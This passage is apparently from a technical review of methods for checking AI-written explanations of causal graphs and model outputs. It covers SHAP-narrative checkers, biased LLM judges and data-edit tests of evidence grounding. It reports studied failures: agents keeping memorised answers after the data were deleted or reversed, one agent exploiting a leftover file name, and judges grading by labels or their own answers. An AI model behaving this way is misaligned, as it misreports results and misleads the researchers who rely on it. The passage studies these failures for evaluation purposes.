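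This makes some sense for an exam, where nobody can answer a question about an edge that the story leaves out. Research reports need the opposite emphasis, because a clinician can still look up an omitted edge in the results but has no reason to look up an invented effect that the report presents as a finding. A checker should therefore block extra effects and unsupported directions, and usually treat a missing edge as a warning. The exception is an omission that changes the meaning of what remains. For example, if the graph had arrows from age to both CRP and fatigue, a report on CRP and fatigue that left out age would be misleading.

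Every edge in the benchmark's graphs has a direction, so its verifier needs no rule against assigning a direction that the graph leaves open. Assigning one is the main error in the IL-6 narrative, and someone adapting the verifier would have to add the rule.

In the benchmark's second test, a model sees only the story and tries to recover the graph. The recovered graph will lack any edge the story fails to convey and include any false edge it suggests. Twelve models each attempted 17 tasks three times and recovered the graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. Three of the six failures were safety refusals by one model, and the other three were errors by models that got the same stories right in their other attempts.

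This test would be useful for causal narratives because it covers the whole text, including headings. A reader of the six sentences about IL-6 would draw IL-6 → CRP → fatigue, but the output has two lines without arrowheads. Both graphs connect the same pairs, so the comparison has to include the marks on the lines. Readers might draw different graphs from an ambiguous sentence such as "CRP links IL-6 to fatigue", and that disagreement would itself be a warning. A reader might also add an arrow from general knowledge, so it would be safer to replace the variable names with X1, X2 and X3 first.

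The near-perfect score is probably a poor guide to how well research reports would do. *CausalDS* chooses variable names to suit the graph, and an auditor rejects names that suggest a direct cause the graph doesn't contain. In the first batch of 895 attempts, 146 failed at this naming stage and only 5 at the story stage. Writing an accurate story was easy once the names suited the graph. But researchers have to keep names like IL-6 and CRP, even when those names suggest a causal direction that the data leave open.

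### Rank, sign and value

Other checkers deal with explanations of prediction models, many of which use SHAP values (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP divides a prediction among the features that went into it. Suppose a model's average prediction is 0.40. Knowing feature A alone changes it to 0.50, knowing B alone changes it to 0.60, and knowing both changes it to 0.80. A therefore adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, and its SHAP value is the average, 0.15. B adds 0.20 or 0.30, so its value is 0.25. The values always add up to the prediction:

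f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ,

which here is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.80. A positive value means that the feature raised the prediction. It doesn't mean that the feature causes the outcome.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a checker for short texts about the four features with the largest SHAP values. A language model extracts three things for each feature: its rank in importance, its sign, and its value for the person or case described. Simple rules then compare these with the SHAP table, and a language model revises the text. The paper tests the system on 100 narratives about exam results, credit, football awards, diabetes and stroke.

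About 30 of the 100 narratives contained an error at the start. In the best set-up, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The kind of feedback mattered a great deal, as the numbers of narratives still marked wrong after two revisions show:

| Model | Type of error only | Type of error and correction | Correction and advice on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
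| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Three of the five models did much better when the feedback included the correct entry, so including the relevant line of the output, as in step 6, is a sensible default. The other two, Claude and GPT-5, could apparently find the entry in the original prompt. Claude's higher count in the second column is partly due to misreadings by the checker, according to He and Martens.

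Advice on coherence undid most of the improvement. The agent that gave it sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order, or reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. An editor improving the flow of a causal narrative could similarly turn two undirected links into a chain of causes, so stylistic editing should come before the final check.

The rules did catch a kind of error that people might miss. In one case, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it lowered the chance. That is more plausible, but it isn't what the prediction model had learned. A language model might similarly reverse an arrow from fatigue to CRP because the opposite direction is more plausible.

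The fall from 30 to 3 is a real improvement, but it should be interpreted cautiously. He and Martens started with the worst of four sets of narratives, to leave room for improvement. The final count comes from the same checker that guided the revisions, and they didn't manually verify the narratives it passed. A feature value that the text doesn't state counts as correct, so a writer can avoid errors by replacing "64%" with "high".

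The most serious gap for causal narratives is that the checker doesn't test the reasons they give. One text that passed said that a football team's fouls hurt a player's chances of an award, "likely reflecting poor discipline that may have disrupted their flow". The SHAP table contained the number of fouls and its influence on the prediction, but nothing about discipline or flow. The checker has fields only for rank, sign and value, so an added mechanism passes unless it changes one of them.

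### Making the contributions add up

A stricter audit requires the numbers in an explanation to add up. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, started with a statistical model that estimates how much an advanced mathematics course would change each student's chance of enrolling in college. They then trained a small language model to reproduce the estimates and explain them. Each explanation divides the estimate into a baseline, contributions from the student's characteristics, and a residual for whatever these leave unexplained. For one student the sum, rounded to three decimals, was

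0.229 − 0.046 − 0.041 + 0.038 + 0.031 − 0.016 + 0.020 = 0.215,

where the first number is the average effect and the last term before the equals sign is the residual. The audit has four layers:

1. The terms add up to the estimate, the text mentions each cited characteristic with its value and contribution, and every number in the text appears in the decomposition.
2. The cited characteristics are the ones that influenced the estimate.
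3. The recommendation matches what the original model implies, or the true effect where it is known.
4. The explanation doesn't recommend the course to students whom it would harm.

For 1,834 students whose records weren't used for training, 98.8% of the explanations passed in full, and the terms added up in 99.7%. Most of the remaining problems were small slips, such as "raises" beside a small negative contribution. The 98.8% evidently doesn't cover recommendations, since the language model recommended the course to every student, including the 34 (1.9%) for whom the original model advised against it. Pan and colleagues used the audit to screen the training examples, but their main results don't include a comparison with an unscreened version, so they don't show how many errors the audit removed.

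Checking that the contributions and the residual add up to the total is also a weaker test than it sounds, because the residual can take any value and so can offset an error in a contribution. The audit also compares the text with a decomposition that the language model wrote itself. The language model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.71 with those of the original model, so a text could match its own decomposition and still misreport the original estimate. A causal narrative has to be compared with the stored output.

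Simulations by Pan and colleagues showed that a language model's text can be consistent without being accurate. They trained the model on either the true effects or the estimates of an imperfect statistical model, and the text passed the audit's grounding check 99.8% of the time in both cases. With the imperfect estimates, however, about 26% of the cited characteristics had no influence on the true effect. In one scenario, the treatment harmed very few people, and the language model recommended it to all of those people.

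When the output includes effect sizes, it is worth checking that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. If a narrative based on a linear model gives IL-6 a total effect of 0.30 on fatigue, with 0.11 direct and 0.24 through CRP, it must contain a mistake, because the parts add up to 0.35.

Pan and colleagues also limited the reasons given in the training texts by supplying the writing model with a short list of phrases derived from the statistical model, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits". This leaves little room for invented mechanisms. But the example explanation also states that attending a private school "lowers the benefit", which is causal wording, although Pan and colleagues regard the decomposition as a description of associations. The sentence passes the audit because its sign and number are correct. To catch the causal verb, the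 audit would need a field for strength of wording.

### Accurate text that explains little

Giving a language model precomputed comparisons can prevent some errors before any checking. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, asked language models to describe how the importance of different features in a stock-prediction model had changed over six months. When Qwen3-32B received only the monthly figures, 70% of its claims matched the evidence. This rose to 90% when a program also supplied the size and direction of each change, and to 99.6% when it added the relations between features, such as which had overtaken which.

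A program could do the same for a causal graph. If the graph shows a dash between IL-6 and CRP, the program can supply the sentence "The data do not determine the direction of this link", so that the language model doesn't have to interpret the dash. It can also list the causal relationships that hold in every graph that fits the data.

Claude Opus 5 rated the resulting stock narratives for 400 cases, with two versions per case. Both versions scored about 4.9 out of 5 for staying within the evidence, but only about 2 out of 5 for combining it into a coherent interpretation. Kim and colleagues suggest that tying every claim to evidence may limit how well a model can connect the claims.

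This is plausible, and the revised narrative about IL-6 has the same problem, since it is accurate but reads like a list. The study doesn't establish the trade-off, though, because the judge didn't rate any narratives written without the restrictions. The low scores could also reflect the model or the output format. Readers may want more context even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Ten people interested in investing rated narratives for usefulness and related qualities. Those that also described similar past periods averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for those that didn't. With so few raters, that difference is only suggestive.

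### When the checker misreads the text

Every method here depends on correctly turning sentences into records, and small error rates add up. If an extractor has an independent 5% chance of misreading each claim, the chance that it misreads at least one of seven claims is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

In the experiments by He and Martens, misreading was the main reason narratives still failed after ten rounds. Vague wording caused much of it. When a text describes one influence as "slight" and another as "minor", even a careful reader can't tell which is larger. Some revisions solved the problem by stating a feature's rank, as in "the second most impactful factor". A causal narrative could similarly use a fixed phrase for each mark on the graph, though this would make the text somewhat repetitive.

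He and Martens also had five models extract the records and take a majority vote. Voting usually helped, and in the best set-up it reduced the number of faulty narratives from 3 to 1. But the models often misread the same sentences. Of 18 misreadings that remained with Claude as the writer, one or two models had the right answer in 14 but were outvoted, and all five were wrong in the other four.

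The misreadings that He and Martens studied were false alarms, which led to an extra round of revision. Missed errors are more dangerous because the loop stops as soon as a narrative passes. If a narrative stays wrong through revision and each check has an independent 10% chance of missing the error, the narrative has a 27% chance of passing by the third check.

Kim and colleagues avoided extraction by asking the writer to supply its own records. Their rules compared the records with the evidence but didn't check the text, so a record could contain "linked" while the sentence beside it contained "raises".

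The rules can also reject good text. One of Kim and colleagues' metrics marked 158 of 800 narratives as failures because they had no "trend" record, although all 158 had a "change" record. The judge identified the direction of the trend from the text in 798 of the 800. A causal checker would make the same mistake if it required the word "linked" and rejected "CRP and fatigue remain associated after accounting for IL-6". Its designers need to decide in advance which expressions are equivalent and have people review a sample of the rejected claims.

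### Judges that justify a verdict afterwards

A language model can judge wording more flexibly than fixed rules can, but the reasons it gives may have little to do with its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by having them compare pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program.

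The judges saw the same summaries twice, first with the labels swapped and then with the correct labels, and changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. They still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts when asked to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.

A procedure that separates evidence from judgement did help. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the texts. It can't edit these notes afterwards and has to base its scores and verdict on them alone. With this procedure, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed.

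The right verdict on two equivalent summaries is a tie. Without labels, judges asked for a direct verdict almost never declared one. They did so in about 71% to 84% of cases when they worked through the four criteria, and in 82% to 94% when they had to fix their evidence first. A greater readiness to declare ties probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the judges who used the criteria still changed most of their verdicts. But the texts were equivalent, so the figures don't measure how firmly the judges would hold to a verdict about texts that really differ. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

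Confident wording had a smaller effect. When Tapwal and colleagues made one summary sound more assertive without changing its content, verdicts shifted towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was 8 to 14 points when the judges worked through the four criteria, and at most 2 points when they had to settle on their evidence before giving a verdict. This matters for causal narratives because a sentence that overstates a result usually sounds more confident than an accurate one. Some judges also reward answers that ignore a change in the data.

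For claim 2, "IL-6 raises CRP", a judge could first copy the line for that pair from the stored output, "IL-6 – CRP, undirected". A program can confirm that the copy is exact. The judge, without knowing who wrote the sentence, then decides whether "raises" gives a direction, and the rules in step 4 determine the label.

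## Testing whether the explanation follows the data

A narrative can pass all these checks even if it isn't based on the data. In the version of the example where IL-6 and fatigue are uncorrelated, the output contains the arrow IL-6 → CRP, so the checker passes the sentence "IL-6 raises CRP". But a language model that ignored the output and relied on textbooks would have written the same sentence. This is harmless here, but such a model would misreport the result on a dataset that conflicts with the textbooks, and readers could learn the most from those datasets.

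Such a model lacks evidence grounding, the property that a conclusion changes when, and only when, the supplied data change.

### Why one run is not enough

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that a single run cannot establish evidence grounding, however closely a reviewer reads it. Suppose two models behave identically on the original data, with the same code, intermediate results and answer, but only one would change its answer if the data pointed the other way. A reviewer who has only the original run sees the same material for both models, so they must reach the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one.

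Reading the record of an agent's run can still expose failures. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, had a language model label the steps that AI agents took in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the records, an agent obtained a result and then carried on without using it. This lapse is a bad sign, but its absence doesn't prove that the answer came from the data.

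### Three edits to the data

Zhang and Li's solution is to run the same model again on edited data. They made three kinds of edit:

- Evidence preserved: they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the donors. The answer should stay the same.
- Evidence withdrawn: they deleted the gene in question, for example, or removed a group needed for a comparison. The model should change its answer or report that the data can't settle the question.
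- Evidence reversed: they swapped the values of two genes, for example, so that the data supported a different answer. The model should give that answer.

For each question, the researchers chose a reference statistic in advance, a simple calculation that determines which answer the data support. They needed to recompute it on every edited file to know the right response to each edit. They also had to remove accidental clues. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

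In one question, agents had to choose which of four genes marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. The reference statistic was each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. With the original data, the agents answered correctly in all 16 runs. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the files, the agents still chose it in all 16 runs, and in only three did they report that the data did not support an answer. One agent wrote that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list and then chose it as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, the agents switched to PAX7 in five runs and stayed with PECAM1 in 11.

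Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) counts a correct answer only if the model also responds properly to withdrawal and reversal:

EGA = Pr[a(E) = c* and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′].

Here a(E), a(W) and a(R) are the answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, c* is the correct answer, and c′ is the answer that the reversed data support. The term flag(W) means that the model reports that the withdrawn data don't support an answer. On the PECAM1 question, ordinary accuracy is 16 out of 16 and EGA is 3 out of 16. EGA doesn't penalise a model for being able to answer correctly without the data, provided it still responds to the data.

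### High accuracy, weak grounding

Zhang and Li tested five models in three agent systems, which let a model write and run code. The main test used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data from the BAISBench benchmark. They chose questions they could settle with a single reference statistic, and dropped four whose official answer the data didn't support.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
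|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (with Sonnet 5) | 100% | Not tested | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude agents in the first rows were 95% accurate with the data and 83% without it, a gain of only 12 percentage points. Their average EGA was 41%. They followed reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When the evidence was withdrawn, they reported in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't determine the answer, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. Preserving the evidence changed answers no more often than rerunning the model, so these failures aren't just random variation.

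The 41% probably understates how often the data played some part. When a gene is missing, a model can still test the other three options and choose the missing gene by elimination. About one in five correct answers fitted this pattern, staying the same after withdrawal but changing after reversal. A similar share stayed the same after both edits, as we would expect if the model had recalled the answer.

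Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest EGA, partly because it often changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn without reporting that any was missing. If EGA requires an explicit report, every agent scores between 17% and 28%. The ranking is uncertain either way because there were only 18 questions. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%.

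The four genetics problems from GeneBench-Pro were synthetic, so the models had little to recall. The agents' main weakness on these problems was imprecise analysis. For example, one edit swapped the patient and control samples, which should reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Opus's estimate moved from 1.87 to −1.87, but the true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it received no credit on either version, the same score as an agent that had ignored the swap. Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed correctly in 53% of cases, while repeated runs on unchanged data agreed in only 47%.

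### What happens when the names are hidden

If prior knowledge competes with the data, models should follow the data more often when they can't use that knowledge. Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with an arbitrary code in the text and files of ten of the single-cell questions, but kept the expression values the same. The table shows averages for the three Claude models.

| Measure | Real gene names | Codes |
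|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

Without data, the models' accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among four options. With data, they were almost as accurate as before, so they could already do the analysis. They also followed reversed evidence far more often, which is the study's best sign that familiar names can stop a model from acting on results it can compute. The two GPT models changed in the same way.

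The model's knowledge may not fully explain the failures, because replacing names with codes also removes other associations the names carry. In the main test, the model also followed reversed evidence about as often when it had answered correctly without data (62% of runs) as when it had not (57%). If recall alone explained the failures, the first figure should be clearly lower than the second.

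In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places and dates in factual documents with fictitious ones. Models then answered reasoning questions up to 15.7% less accurately, but their wrong answers rarely matched the real-world fact. Familiar content seems to help models reason, as well as giving them answers to recall.

Removing names can also make models less accurate. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), language models predicted numbers from a few examples, and correct variable names reduced their percentage error by about 9 points compared with anonymous ones. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced names such as "smoking" with X1 and X2 in yes-or-no causal questions. On questions about interventions, the accuracy of five small models fell from 62% to 54%, barely better than guessing. There was almost no drop on questions whose variables already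 had invented names. Hiding names is therefore better as a test than as a permanent practice, and a weak model may fail the test simply because it can't do the task.

### Scores that prefer the old answer

An evaluator that checks answers against a fixed key will mark a model down for following reversed evidence. Zhang and Li measured the probability that a run that followed the reversal outscored one that did not, counting ties as half. This probability should be near 1 for a good evaluator, but it was 0.11 for the benchmark's own score. It was 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6-Sol when they acted as judges with access to a condensed record of each run.

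The judges had the original answer key and didn't know about the edits, so they were partly doing what the prompt required. With a new prompt specifying that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, the figures rose to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT-5.6-Sol. The new prompt helped less with withdrawn evidence.

A judge model can also grade by its own answer instead of the reference it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told models to grade strictly by the new reference. On science questions, replacing each answer with a random one of the same type cut GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop nearly vanished when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so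 some newer models largely avoid the problem. An affected judge could reject a sentence that correctly reports a surprising arrow, even when it has the right graph.

Zhang and Li also gave the agents the option of answering that the data were insufficient. On intact data the agents never chose it, and their accuracy didn't suffer. On withdrawn data they chose it in 57% of runs, and the benchmark credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. The option helped little with reversed evidence, because reversed data still support an answer. For the synthetic problems, comparing each new answer with the model's own earlier one gave credit to runs like the one in which Opus answered 1.87 and then −1.87. The extra option matters most for a causal narrator, whose instructions should make "the data do not determine this" an acceptable answer.

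### When distrust is reasonable

In one reversed dataset, the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein of rod cells, was most active in cones. Sonnet concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from known biology. EGA counts this run as a failure, which seems harsh. The agent disclosed its reason, and its answer could well be the best guess in a real laboratory, where a well-known gene that appears active in the wrong cells is often the result of a labelling error.

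But distrust can't explain most of the failures. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Some reversals looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, and agents followed only 67% of those, compared with 61% overall. Zhang and Li add that the agents applied their suspicion selectively, to the evidence that contradicted the expected answer.

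Models can also rely too heavily on the information they receive. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, inserted plausible wrong answers into web search results and found that agents repeated them in 68% of cases. Even on questions they answered correctly without searching, agents adopted the wrong answer 56% of the time. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models making a series of biochemical decisions revised their beliefs more than new data justified. Following the evidence does not by itself make a model reliable, since a model that repeated whatever it received would do well after a reversal.

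These findings may be compatible. The search results stated the wrong answer outright, whereas Zhang and Li's agents had to compute their answer from the data. A causal narrator receives a finished graph, so it may behave more like the agents given search results. If so, it would respond more to a changed graph but be less likely to question a bad one.

### Editing the graph instead of the data

A test that takes less work is to edit an intermediate result instead of the data. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on tasks where an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, query or record of steps, fully determines the answer. In one task, a model filled in a marking scheme for a chemistry answer and then gave a total score. The researchers changed an entry in the scheme and asked for the score again. On three of the four tasks, the share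 of cases in which the answer matched the structure both before and after the edit was roughly 20 percentage points lower than the share in which it matched before the edit.

Some of the gap came from difficulty computing the answer from the structure. When the model only had to pass the structure to a program that computed the answer, the gap mostly fell below 3 points. Stronger instructions to follow the edited structure had little consistent effect. Training on examples of following and ignoring an edit worked better, raising one model's score on the marking task from 52% to 73%, but it did not help that model with fact-checking. The tests used open models, and Qwen 3 ran without its reasoning mode, so stronger systems may do better.

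*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* reports the closest test to explaining a causal graph. Qwen3.5-27B judged whether a causal claim followed from a CPDAG, and the researchers then substituted another valid CPDAG that reversed the correct answer. Given only the graph and the claim, the model switched to the new answer in 90% of cases. In a separate test, replacing the model's own graphs with correct ones removed most of its remaining errors, so more of them came from building the graph than from reading it. This is encouraging for a causal narrator, which receives a finished graph. But the variables in these questions were letters such as A and B, so general knowledge could not suggest an answer that conflicted with the graph.

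Language models do use general knowledge when a story is about real events. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4o could tell if one event caused another according to a short text. When the text agreed with the model's general knowledge, the model was right 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, as in a text where streambank erosion leads to higher prices, accuracy fell to 52%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 58%. But when the model first extracted a causal graph from the text and the researchers read the answer off that graph, accuracy was 93%.

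In related tests with invented stories, the benefit disappeared when the model was shown the story along with its graph. The model was also biased towards treating whichever event came first as the cause. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this bias is worth testing for because a table of edges also lists its variables in some order.

### Applying the test to the narrative

Zhang and Li scored answers chosen from fixed lists. Their percentages may not carry over to narratives, which contain many claims, have no list of options to eliminate, and can leave a question open. Their method still applies to narratives if we track each claim instead of a single answer.

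Begin by shuffling the 500 rows and listing the columns in a different order. No claim should change, apart from the variation between repeated runs. Then swap the contents of the IL-6 and CRP columns but leave the headings in place. The column headed "IL-6" now correlates with fatigue at 0.50, and the one headed "CRP" at 0.31. The reference statistics are the partial correlations: 0.41 for IL-6 and fatigue given CRP, and 0.014 for CRP and fatigue given IL-6. PC therefore returns

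CRP – IL-6 – fatigue.

A final test is to replace IL-6, CRP and fatigue in the original data with V1, V2 and V3, so that the output becomes V1 – V2 – V3. The replacement has to cover the study description as well as the table. The models could still answer one of Zhang and Li's questions without data because they recognised the study from its background. Removing only the description isn't enough either, because variable names can themselves carry strong cues, as *DMCD* (2026) points out.

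The second and third columns below give the number of compatible graphs in which each claim holds.

| Claim | Original data | Columns swapped | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. IL-6 and CRP are linked (r = 0.60). | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3: must stay | Must become "V1 and V2 are linked (r = 0.60)" |
| 2. IL-6 raises CRP. | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3: still open | No basis for a direction |
| 3. It does so through STAT3. | Not in the data | Not in the data | Must disappear |
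| 4. CRP causes fatigue by crossing the blood-brain barrier. | 2 of 3, without the mechanism | 0 of 3 as a direct cause: must change | Must disappear |
| 5. CRP carries the whole effect of IL-6 on fatigue. | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3: must change | No basis for an effect |
| 6. Lowering IL-6 should relieve fatigue. | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3: still open | No basis for advice |

After the swap, sentence 1 must stay, but sentences 4 and 5 must change because CRP no longer has a direct link to fatigue or lies between IL-6 and fatigue. If the model still writes that CRP acts on the brain, its explanation isn't following the output. When the names are replaced, only sentence 1 can remain, with the new names.

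Sentences 2, 3 and 6 are harder to test because the data don't settle them, so the swap doesn't contradict them. They shouldn't appear as findings in either version, but if they do, the way they change with the edits can show where they came from. If the model still writes "IL-6 raises CRP" after the swap but gives no direction when the variables are called V1 and V2, it probably took the direction from the names. If it writes "V1 raises V2", it may be treating the first variable as the cause, and changing the column order will help show whether it is.

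Sentence 6 could mislead a tester because the swap gives it more support. Lowering IL-6 would now relieve fatigue in two of the three graphs instead of one, so a model that repeats the sentence from memory will appear to have followed the data.

A tester can withdraw evidence by deleting the CRP column but leaving CRP in the study description. The data then contain only a correlation of 0.31 between IL-6 and fatigue, and the narrative should state that CRP data are missing. If it still places CRP between the other two, the model has supplied that link from its training.

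The chain has no arrows, so none of these edits tests whether the model follows a direction that the data determine. The data in which IL-6 and fatigue are uncorrelated can test this, because the output is IL-6 → CRP ← fatigue. Swapping the IL-6 and CRP columns changes the output to CRP → IL-6 ← fatigue, which makes "IL-6 raises CRP" false in every compatible graph.

Each version needs several runs. Even if a model follows the swap in all ten runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). A program can score the runs with the claim records from the sentence-level check, using the output for the edited data as the reference.

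A model should not fail this test for flagging the swapped result as implausible. It could write, "The analysis directs the edge from CRP to IL-6. This conflicts with established physiology, so the columns may be mislabelled." Unlike a narrative that silently restores IL-6 → CRP, this one reports the changed result and gives the reader a reason to check the data.

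## Checking a proposed mechanism against outside evidence

Editing the data can show whether a model took "IL-6 raises CRP by activating STAT3" from the dataset or from the variable names, but not whether the claim is true. The graph can't show that either, because nobody measured STAT3. Keeping the mechanism in the report requires evidence from curated databases, published studies, or experiments that changed one variable and measured another.

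### What each kind of evidence can show

The checker first splits the mechanism into links, because evidence for one link isn't evidence for the next. In Sentence 3, the first link is that IL-6 activates STAT3 in liver cells, and the second is that STAT3 switches on CRP production. For each link, the checker writes down what acts on what, in which direction and in which tissue, and then looks for evidence.

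| Source | How to check a link | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated database | Look up both entities and note the relation, tissue, species and type of evidence in the entry | Curators found published support for the relation | Whether the relation holds in this tissue and population |
| Literature | Search for studies for and against, open them, and note what the researchers changed and measured | Someone observed the relation under certain conditions | Whether the relation is causal, if nobody intervened; whether the conditions are comparable |
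| Perturbation experiment | Find an experiment that changed the first entity, measured the second and had a control group | Changing the first entity changes the second in that system | Whether the same happens elsewhere, and through which steps |

Outside evidence for a mechanism shows that it can operate, which is weaker than the usual claim in a causal narrative. Influenza causes coughing through well-documented steps, but the people coughing in a particular waiting room may all be doing so because they smoke. To explain the result from the 500 people, a mechanism also has to be active in them and strong enough to account for the association. A mechanism may be real even if it has no database entry.

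### Looking claims up in databases

GeneAgent automates the database check for lists of genes. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 drafts a name for the biological process that the genes share and a few paragraphs of explanation, using a prompt from Hu and colleagues, whose reviewers had to check such essays by hand.
2. The system turns the draft into single claims, such as the claim that six named genes are involved in a certain signalling pathway.
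3. A verification agent uses the gene names to query 18 databases. It labels each claim supported, partially supported or refuted, and attaches the evidence.
4. GPT-4 revises the process name and the explanation. The system then checks both again before GPT-4 writes the final version.

The researchers tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets with known names and compared it with GPT-4 using the same prompt without verification. They blocked database sources that contained a test's answers. The average similarity between the generated and correct names rose from 0.689 with GPT-4 to 0.705 with GeneAgent on the largest collection, from 0.708 to 0.761 on cancer protein sets, and from 0.722 to 0.736 on a third collection. These gains are modest, but the number of near-perfect names (similarity above 0.9) rose from 104 to 170.

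GeneAgent made 15,903 claims in this test. The verification agent supported 84% of those it could check and refuted 8%. Reviewers examined its decisions on 132 claims from ten gene sets and judged 122 (92%) correct. However, their instructions were to compare each decision with the evidence the agent had retrieved, so a decision based on an outdated or irrelevant database entry would still count as correct. The 92% therefore measures how well the agent reads its evidence, not how often the claims are true.

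*GeneAgent* also reports that the agent sometimes rejected a correct name because the databases didn't cover it, and sometimes accepted a wrong one because it had queried an unsuitable database.

GeneAgent still comes closest of the systems described here to testing whether a claim is true, because it compares the claim with what curators have recorded about the genes involved. It would probably support the STAT3 claim. The claim about CRP and the brain would be harder to check, because gene databases mostly describe what genes do and which diseases they are linked to, not whether a protein passes from the blood into the brain.

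### What a citation proves

*BIOGEN* (Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains clusters of bacterial genes whose activity rises and falls together. A retriever collects abstracts from PubMed and protein records from UniProt, a small language model (Mistral 7B) writes an interpretation, and three critics score it. The paper reports a hallucination rate of zero on all five datasets.

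That figure depends on an unusual definition:

H = 1 − (interpretations with at least one verifiable identifier) / (all interpretations).

The measure counts an interpretation as free of hallucination if a PubMed number, DOI or UniProt accession appears anywhere in the text. An interpretation with ten invented mechanisms and a single one of these identifiers would therefore pass. The measure tests whether a reader has something to look up, but not whether the cited source supports the claim.

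In this case the sources often couldn't have supported claims about particular genes. Hossain and colleagues examined 372 records that the system had retrieved for its main dataset, on *Salmonella*, and found that 99.7% didn't mention the gene in question. They describe the evidence as mostly general context about the organism or pathway. In two of the other datasets, the measured similarity between the interpretations and the retrieved evidence was about zero, yet the hallucination rate was zero there too.

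The baseline language model had a hallucination rate of 0.10 on ten clusters, which means that nine of its ten texts contained an identifier. It had no retrieval, so it must have produced those identifiers from memory. The paper describes a check of their format but no check that they belong to relevant papers.

The results are inconsistent about how much retrieval helps. One table gives a rate of 0 for retrieval without critics, and another gives 1. Hossain and colleagues conclude from the second table that the critics make the output traceable, but the critics score the text without rewriting it. The paper acknowledges that no biologist assessed the interpretations.

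Citations are still useful because they let a reader check whether a source is relevant, but someone has to open the source to do so. A report on IL-6 and CRP could cite a real paper after every sentence and have a hallucination rate of zero by this definition, even if none of the papers concerned fatigue.

### Terms that appear together

In *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* (Tyagin, Valipour and colleagues, 2025), the checker examines individual statements. The system, HGCR, explains how two biomedical concepts might be connected:

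1. It builds a network from the abstracts in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. Two concepts get a link if they appear in the same abstract, even in different sentences.
2. It finds short paths between the two concepts, ranks them, and passes abstracts from the best ones to a language model, which writes an explanation.
3. A program extracts statements from the explanation in the form subject, verb, object, such as "IL-6 stimulates CRP".
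4. A second program, AGATHA, looks for each statement in a stored network of known relations. If the statement isn't there, AGATHA scores its plausibility and compares the score with those of randomly generated pairs of related concepts. A score in the top 10% is enough to pass.
5. If a statement fails, the system replaces the abstract that probably led to it and has the model write the explanation again, up to five times.

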